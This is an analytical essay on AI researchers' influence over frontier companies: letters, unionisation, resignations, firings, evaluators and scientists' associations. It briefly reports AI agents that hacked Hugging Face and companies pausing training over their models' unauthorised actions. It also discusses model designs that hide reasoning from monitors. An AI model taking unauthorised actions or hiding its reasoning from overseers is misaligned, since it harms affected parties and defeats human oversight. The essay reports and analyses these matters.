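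In the letters against military contracts, employees unsuccessfully asked their companies to turn down a large customer. But in July staff and management wanted roughly the same thing, so the letter was closer to joint lobbying than to a labour dispute.

The letter may still have had an effect that neither group could have had alone. When Altman or Amodei tells the White House that AI development may need to be slowed, an official can assume he is looking after his company. It is harder to dismiss the chief scientists of three competing firms and several hundred engineers who agree with him, especially when some of those engineers work for Zuckerberg. In the weeks that followed, the leaders of several companies spoke more openly in favour of pacing. The breach at Hugging Face and the incidents disclosed later probably did more to persuade them, but the letter showed that many of their own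 staff would welcome the change.

### OpenAI changes course

OpenAI's policies on regulation are a better test of staff influence, because the company had been resisting rules that many of its researchers wanted. Curi reports that OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill for independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, also scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, the political fund that opposes most AI regulation. Employees told Curi that they had helped cause the broader shift.

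OpenAI partly disputes this. A spokesperson said that debate inside the company was good, but that its positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology and how fast that was advancing. As a third explanation, people close to the companies told Curi that the public had turned against AI, some regulation looked inevitable, and executives preferred to shape it. All of this was happening in the same few months, so the causes are hard to separate.

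The donation is probably the clearest case. Some of OpenAI's researchers had criticised the fund in public, and Brockman then did what they wanted, though he may also have noticed that the fund was becoming a political embarrassment. The breach at Hugging Face gave OpenAI a strong reason of its own to look cooperative on the bills. But an OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, which is the mechanism Belfield's theory describes.

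The most persuasive testimony to the researchers' influence comes from a source close to the Trump administration, who complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. This source disliked the result and had much less reason than employees to exaggerate their influence. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner. The changes matched what many employees wanted, and would probably have come later or in a weaker form without the employees. It is too early to know whether the changes will last.

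Belfield suggested in 2020 that AI staff might hold something like a veto over military work, so that a government and a company could not change course without their agreement. Curi likewise writes that any deal the companies strike will have to satisfy their top scientists. Google's contract with the Pentagon shows that these claims are too strong. Researchers can make a policy harder to carry out, but an employer that wants it enough will go ahead despite their opposition.

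Alexander believes that OpenAI's accusations against the three employees it fired in October were false, and that the company wanted to make an example of someone after a leak about its experiments. OpenAI says the three had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. Either way, the staff could influence the company's lobbying and still not protect their colleagues.

### The Google DeepMind union

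Staff at DeepMind's London office are trying to form the first recognised union at a leading AI company. In early May 2026, the office's members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted on whether to request recognition, and 98 per cent of those voting were in favour. Only union members took part, not employees in general (Fortune, 2026), although several headlines announced that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise. The CWU and a second union, Unite, asked to represent about 1,000 people.

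Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists their demands, which are mostly about what Google sells. The workers want Israel and the US military to stop using Google's AI, and Google to restore its old promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. A developer told The National that hundreds of people had signed earlier petitions and received "non-answers" (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026).

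Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to talk through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The CWU called the talks a historic first in its announcement, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The offer opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. After that, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union.

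By 1 December the dispute was heading for a ballot of about 1,200 employees, Steinhorn reports. The unions need more votes for than against, and the organisers hope that over half the office will take part. The 98 per cent may not predict the result. In November the British staff of Rockstar Games rejected union recognition by 1,163 votes to 381 on a turnout of 93 per cent, as GamesRadar+'s *Following GTA 6 release, Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal* reports. DeepMind's staff have different grievances, but well-paid technical employees do not always want a union, even when a committed group of colleagues does.

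Winning recognition would give the union less than its members want. DeepMind's managers argue that it could negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts people work on. The law largely supports them. According to the British government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1*, compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss more, and the right to refuse a project might be the easiest demand to present as a question of working conditions. But that right would not stop the project if a colleague was willing to work on it.

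The union's leverage would come mainly from its members' ability to withhold work. DeepMind staff have discussed "research strikes", in which they would keep working but avoid anything likely to improve Gemini much. Gemini is worth far more to Google than any one military contract, and managers would find such a strike hard to police because research often fails anyway. But Liguori told Steinhorn that a strike was not close. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also raises the possibility that Google might respond by slowing its investment in Britain.

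Employees elsewhere have done best when they complained about their own treatment. In November 2018, about 20,000 Google workers walked out for a day over sexual harassment, and Belfield writes that they helped end the company's practice of forcing full-time staff to take disputes to private arbitration. In 2026, more than 1,600 people at Meta signed a petition against software that records their computer use to train AI. Meta let them pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time, a small concession, but more than Google's staff got from their letter against classified work.

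A permanent union would at least spare employees from organising from scratch against each new contract. Two Google employees made this point in 2018 while circulating a letter against a censored search engine for China, calling organising against one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

### Deals between staff at rival companies

In the United States, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff supports employees who want to organise and is exploring what form an organisation could take. Alexander, who has been in touch with organisers, expects informal groups rather than recognised unions. He suggests that they demand things their employers have already half-promised, such as giving outside evaluators the same access as employees by a fixed date. They could also ask how a company divides its computing power between safety and other work. He argues that employees who trust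 their managers also have a reason to join, because a company's promises are more believable when someone inside will protest if it breaks them.

His most ambitious idea is that staff at different companies could agree on shared limits. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a "looped transformer", a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to monitor, and say that Anthropic will build one first if they don't. OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to threaten a strike against the same design. If both groups refused to build it, neither company would have to fear that the other would build it first. This would remove the main problem in the invented example, where the departure of forty researchers helped a rival.

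Alexander says unions negotiating with each other attract less antitrust scrutiny than companies do. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so two chief executives who privately agreed to hold back a design could face serious legal trouble. Workers have more freedom because Congress exempted ordinary union activity from these laws in 1914 and strengthened the protection in the 1930s.

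But the exemption is weakest when unions and employers act together. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled that a New York electricians' union had lost it by joining local manufacturers and contractors in a scheme to shut out competitors. Twenty years later the court held that a union may not agree with one group of employers to impose terms on others. Alexander's example comes close to such an agreement if Altman quietly encourages his staff to call Anthropic. Alexander admits that this may be borderline legal and that much would depend on whether it looked like a "nod-and-wink deal" between the two chief executives. It would also matter whether the demand concerned working conditions, and it is doubtful whether a model's internal design counts as one.

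The claim is therefore most plausible when employees act alone and over their own jobs, for instance by resisting plans to automate AI research, and least plausible when the companies would like to slow down and need their staff to arrange it for them. Alexander finds the second situation the most promising. The legal risk doesn't trouble him much, because he thinks human-level AI might arrive before a court case ended and that the publicity would help. Employees with a mortgage and a visa might worry more about a court case than he does. Companies that want a common limit have a safer route, because competitors are allowed to ask the government for one jointly, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they endorsed Pacing the Frontier.

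Even a lawful deal would bind only the companies whose staff had joined it. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the looped transformer, though he hopes governments might adopt a limit once the staff of two companies had agreed on it. Anthropic could also ignore anything OpenAI's staff demanded of it, since it has to bargain only with its own staff.

Each group would also need to know that the other was keeping to the agreement. Employees are better placed than any inspector to notice that their company has started training a forbidden design, but they would have to reveal the sort of information their confidentiality agreements cover to warn their counterparts at a rival company.

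## The case for organising outside the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed their employees' letter on pacing, so a senator who read it could not tell how far the employees were speaking for themselves. This doubt matters most when Congress works out the details of a law. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating late in 2026. To halt the training of a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to persuade a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The order would lapse after 45 days, and the states would lose most of their AI safety laws. Some of Anthropic's researchers may think these terms far too weak. But many of them hold shares that a stricter law could make less valuable, and they would have to contradict their employer in public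 to object.

One argument for leaving the AI companies is that researchers have much more to lose by speaking out than the atomic scientists had in 1945. Some campaigners argue, less convincingly, that nobody on the companies' payroll can be independent. Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to pause the most advanced AI development. In an interview for Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she argued that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. That goes too far, because many of the scientists who attacked the War Department's bill in the autumn of 1945 still worked at laboratories the Army paid for.

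### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose work underlies modern AI, published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, in the newsletter Transformer. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work.

Bengio (2026) starts with his own mistake, which was to play down colleagues' warnings for years. He now thinks he believed whatever allowed him to go on doing work he loved. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. He was sincere at the time, so his readers may be making the same mistake without realising it.

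He grants that employees have far more information and resources than the public, which is the best reason for staying. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

Bengio thinks the companies' leaders can't be relied on either. A week earlier he had briefed the UN Security Council, where Altman and Amodei gave speeches much like his own. Yet in his view they behave as if they have no choice, saying that China or a less careful American rival would otherwise get there first. He rejects both arguments because he believes no country or company is ready to build such systems safely, so it would not help for the "right" one to win. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate in time.

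He ends by offering somewhere to go, LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in the month he wrote, and he says there is a plan to raise billions more. It has no shareholders, and it is short of time and people.

This last step is the weakest. Bengio was recruiting for his own organisation, and $200 million is about a fifth of the value of the options held by Anthropic's chief financial officer. LawZero may do good research, but it cannot yet train models as large as those its recruits would leave behind.

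The letter could also draw the wrong people out of the companies, because those who put safety first tend to work on safety. A company that lost all of them could go on training models much as before, with fewer people checking. Losing the engineers who design the next model would delay it, but Bengio is less likely to persuade them. One exception is Robert O'Callahan, who, Zvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

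Bengio compares the present with 1946, when, he says, the Baruch Plan failed because neither side would leave the arms race first. But Stalin would very probably have refused any American offer, and resignations from American AI companies put no direct pressure on Chinese laboratories.

### The argument over "SURA"

That autumn Scott Alexander, who wants researchers to organise inside the companies, argued against leaving in an essay called "Against SURA" (Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness). He defines SURA, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, as the view that companies worried about AI safety should stop even if their rivals carry on. Its supporters also hold that worried employees should quit, whatever their job and however their company compares with others, and that countries should stop unilaterally.

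Alexander supports Plan A, a worldwide pause, but doubts that it will happen. He therefore also wants to prepare for Plan C, in which the more careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make their models safe. Plan C depends on those companies having many employees who worry about safety. If those employees leave to campaign for Plan A and the campaign fails, the companies will keep racing with staff who worry less about safety.

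A little arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a worldwide pause, and a 95 per cent chance that humanity comes through safely if it happens. (Both figures are invented.) Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent, so take the chance of coming through a race as 75 per cent. Let a wave of resignations raise the chance of a pause by a small amount *a* and lower the chance of surviving a race by a small amount *c*. The resignations do more good than harm if

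*a* × (0.95 − 0.75) > 0.9 × *c*

which means that *a* must be more than 4.5 times *c*. Someone who expects a race to end in catastrophe nine times out of ten would replace 0.75 with 0.10. For that person *a* need only be slightly larger than *c*. Two people can therefore agree about everything resignations do and still disagree about whether to resign, because one is more hopeful about the race.

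In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Alexander gave a very good version of Plan C a better than 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one company to solve the problem alone with a lead of six to twelve months.

Vitalik Buterin (2026) raises a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has long admired Alexander, thinks Plan C is in practice the same as cruder calls for American dominance. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up a dangerous technology so that others don't get it first. The history of the industry gives him some support, because companies founded to stop a rival from winning have added to the competition. Alberto writes in *The Singularity Paradox* that people founded xAI so that Anthropic would not win, Anthropic so that OpenAI would not, and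 OpenAI so that DeepMind would not.

Alexander replies that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the more careful companies. He accepts that the companies may fail to agree on a pause. Part of his reply appears in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026).

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) is probably the most useful contribution. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that Alexander attacked only the weakest kind of unilateral pause. A company could stop training more capable models under conditions it chose, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if no rival paused too. It would lose some of its lead, but not permanently leave the field to others. Such a pause would also need employees who could persuade their managers to try it, so it is hard to count as an argument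 for leaving.

People in this debate often discuss the choice as if a whole group were making it, but each researcher decides individually whether to resign. One resignation barely changes what a company can build and may attract a great deal of attention, though the twentieth will attract much less.

### What Coxon's resignation changed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in his first post on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (International Business Times) reports that he had worked on training models at OpenAI from 2023 until July and only then moved to Anthropic, so he knew OpenAI much better. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with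 our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but believed they had to build such AI first because no rival would be as responsible.

Within days the post had more than 100 million views. Researchers had resigned with warnings before. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that in February Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a letter saying the world was in peril. Neither resignation alarmed Congress nearly as much.

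Two things had changed by September. The evaluator METR had just published its investigation of how hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, so people had a recent event to connect with the warning. And senior people who still worked at Anthropic said that Coxon was right. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, though he judged current models fairly low-risk. He also admitted that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Because Hubinger had stayed at the company, he was much harder to dismiss as disgruntled than a departing employee.

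Employees had been saying such things to each other for some time. One wrote in a staff chat that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was willing to slow down alongside rival companies. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with it.

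The companies' conduct changed less than their leaders' language. Nolan notes that both companies had paused some training to investigate their models' unauthorised actions, but OpenAI had also started training a much more powerful model on 28 August. In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done poorly in safety tests. Zvi records in *AI #195* that by mid-November OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released new models.

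In Washington, members of both parties demanded action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of the House. Nate Soares, whose institute has warned about superintelligence for years, told a reporter that about six members of Congress came through with urgent questions during a meeting planned with one. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with bringing three senators from opposite sides together on one bill.

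The dates don't support that. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) names the senators as Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, and reports that Thune said in late July that he had been working on the legislation for quite a while. A bipartisan House group also proposed compulsory security audits in July. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a California law on AI auditors the day after Coxon's post, but the legislature must have passed it before Coxon resigned. Hallas's *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (2026) reports that President Trump largely dismissed the warnings as fearmongering.

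Coxon's clearest effect was on public attention. The pollster David Shor, whom Zvi quotes, found that AI had gained as much importance to voters in a week as in the previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Congress had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk by early December.

It is also unclear what law Coxon wanted. Mint's *'They want to slow down'* reports that he suggested on NBC's *Meet the Press* that Congress let the leading companies regulate themselves while it worked out a lasting framework. He thought their leaders sincerely wanted to slow down. This advice was odd, because he had just called two of those companies irresponsible. The atomic scientists who went to Washington in October 1945 opposed a particular bill and had worked out a list of objections to it together. Coxon had an enormous audience for about a week, but no association had prepared demands for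 him to present.

Others left around the same time. Josh Engels resigned from Google. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August and was about to join METR. Benton explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit in late September and criticised the company in *The Atlantic*. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports his main charge, that OpenAI's "unimpeded optimism" had become dangerous. OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Robinson knew more than most about how the company described its risks to the public, so his criticism deserved as much attention as Coxon's, but it got less. Within days, OpenAI was in the news for dismissing three people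 who had wanted to stay.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

While a safety researcher at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Zvi quotes the remark in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

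All three had been working on ways for outsiders to check the company. Korbak was METR's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped popularise the word "pacing". Balesni was trying to arrange something close to Alexander's imagined deal between employees of rival companies. Current models write out their reasoning as they work, so people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. In August Balesni and others proposed that the companies agree not to build models that hide this reasoning.

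The fullest account of what followed is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's newest model used a secret technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's investigators, looking for the leak, suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, of passing on the information, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of their chats with him on the messaging app Signal were set to disappear. A week later the company called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

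OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company has not said publicly what the breach was.

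The researchers deny leaking anything. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they stayed within their jobs while the company was still working out rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. Korbak says a manager told him, without giving details, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Wang said the reason given to her was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and says she reported the mistake within minutes.

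Zvi reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. The researchers have described specific events and OpenAI has not, which counts in their favour. But the public evidence does not settle the dispute, because a company that had really found a leak might also withhold the details to protect the design or avoid a lawsuit.

Whoever is right, the law would probably not have helped them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who explained that California protects employees who take a concern to the government or their own managers, but not those who take it to a private group or the press. He thought the law probably should not protect the latter. Companies do need some secrets, but groups such as METR depend on people like Korbak to tell them where to look, and those people may now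 be more careful. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders.

### Access from outside

Outside researchers can study only what the companies release or agree to show them. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, which critics thought was too little. Yet their findings probably did more than any petition to persuade people that the danger was real, and Coxon himself called METR's report a shock.

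Access has improved since then. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", though not to the designs of its models. An evaluator with this access can learn nearly as much as an employee without holding the company's shares. OpenAI kept working with outside evaluators, so the dismissed researchers' worst fear has not come true, but METR said the company had redacted some findings from a later pilot. A company can still end such an arrangement or limit what it covers, unless a law requires it to let evaluators in.

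People who leave also give up their influence over daily decisions. Someone on a safety team can object to a test before it runs or insist that a report mention a bad result. METR usually learns of such choices afterwards, if at all. Wiblin replies that companies respond to public criticism, partly because they fear that their own staff will conclude they are on the wrong side and leave. If so, outside criticism works best when a company still employs people who would be troubled by it.

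### What the scientists' bodies do

Bengio takes part in most of the international work. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. About a hundred experts write it, some thirty countries name representatives to advise them, and the British government pays for the secretariat. The report summarises the evidence and makes no policy recommendations. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

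Both are government advisory panels, however independent their members are. They can give officials a common set of facts, as the Geneva experts did on nuclear tests in 1958, but they cannot campaign for a bill.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble Pugwash. Since October 2023, small groups of prominent Western and Chinese scientists have met privately, with philanthropic funding, and published joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, participants from both sides agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. No government has made this requirement law, and the leading American companies now say openly that they want to automate AI research.

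The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the closest to a scientists' association. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, leads it, and individuals can join. It promotes research and asks governments for stronger safety rules. Its main activity so far has been an annual conference, first held in Paris in February 2025, so it looks more like a learned society than a lobby.

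Two American non-profits organise most of the public statements. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no laboratory paused. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Well over 100,000 people have signed that statement. No such ban has become law, although Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a similar one in September 2026.

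The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. On 18 November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, the Center published another statement, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and that in February it had dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to advance faster, but the sale went ahead.

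### Have signatures changed any law?

The best example is in Europe, where the Future of Life Institute's letter gave legislators a good occasion to announce something they already had strong reasons to do. In April 2023, three weeks after the letter, members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied publicly and promised rules for very powerful AI, which the final Act includes. By then, the Institute's staff had been lobbying for years to have general-purpose systems included, and ChatGPT had made it obvious that the original draft was out of date.

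The 2023 statement on extinction also helped put the subject on the agenda. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at it carefully, and months later he hosted the Bletchley summit. The summit produced the Safety Report and encouraged several countries to set up institutes to test models, but none of this was binding on companies.

Lobbying has come closer to producing law than signed statements have. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored a California bill that would have required AI developers to take precautions against catastrophe. Legislators passed it in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law than the campaigners wanted. They probably would not have got even that by only collecting signatures.

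### Money and members

Outside bodies also have financial ties to the industry. Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million on paper in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, led an early round of investment in Anthropic, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is among the largest funders of AI safety groups, also invested. If Anthropic's staff give away some of their new wealth, as many have promised, more of the field may depend on the value of Anthropic's shares. Coxon has pledged to donate his. The Center for AI Safety has taken money from Moskovitz's foundation, but it still attacked Anthropic just before the share sale. However, Pugwash's trouble with Cyrus Eaton shows that critics can use a donor against scientists even when he has not influenced their work.

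Government funding comes with its own conditions. Canada and Germany can fund LawZero without sharing in any AI company's profits, but each would like its own AI industry.

The early Federation of American Scientists had very little money, but it had members at every major laboratory. They were grouped in local associations that could decide on a position and send people to Washington to argue for it. None of the present scientists' bodies has all of that. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety have lobbyists, but people who sign their statements do not become voting members. Russell's association has members but no comparable network of chapters or lobbying operation.

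PauseAI US has members, local groups and a director who has moved to Washington, so it resembles the Federation in form more than any of them does. But it is a citizens' group, and few of its members build AI. The street movement is also small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at a protest outside Anthropic in March 2026 at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Open membership also carries a risk. In April, police arrested a man over a petrol bomb thrown at Altman's house. He had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public chat server, and the organisation had to explain that it condemned all violence.

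An outside association would not have to wait for more people to resign from AI companies, because about a third of new AI PhDs still go to universities or the government. Academics can join an association, pay dues and visit a senator without asking a company's permission. They could explain most of what a law on AI would need to cover, though they would have to rely on METR or someone inside a company for information about the newest models.
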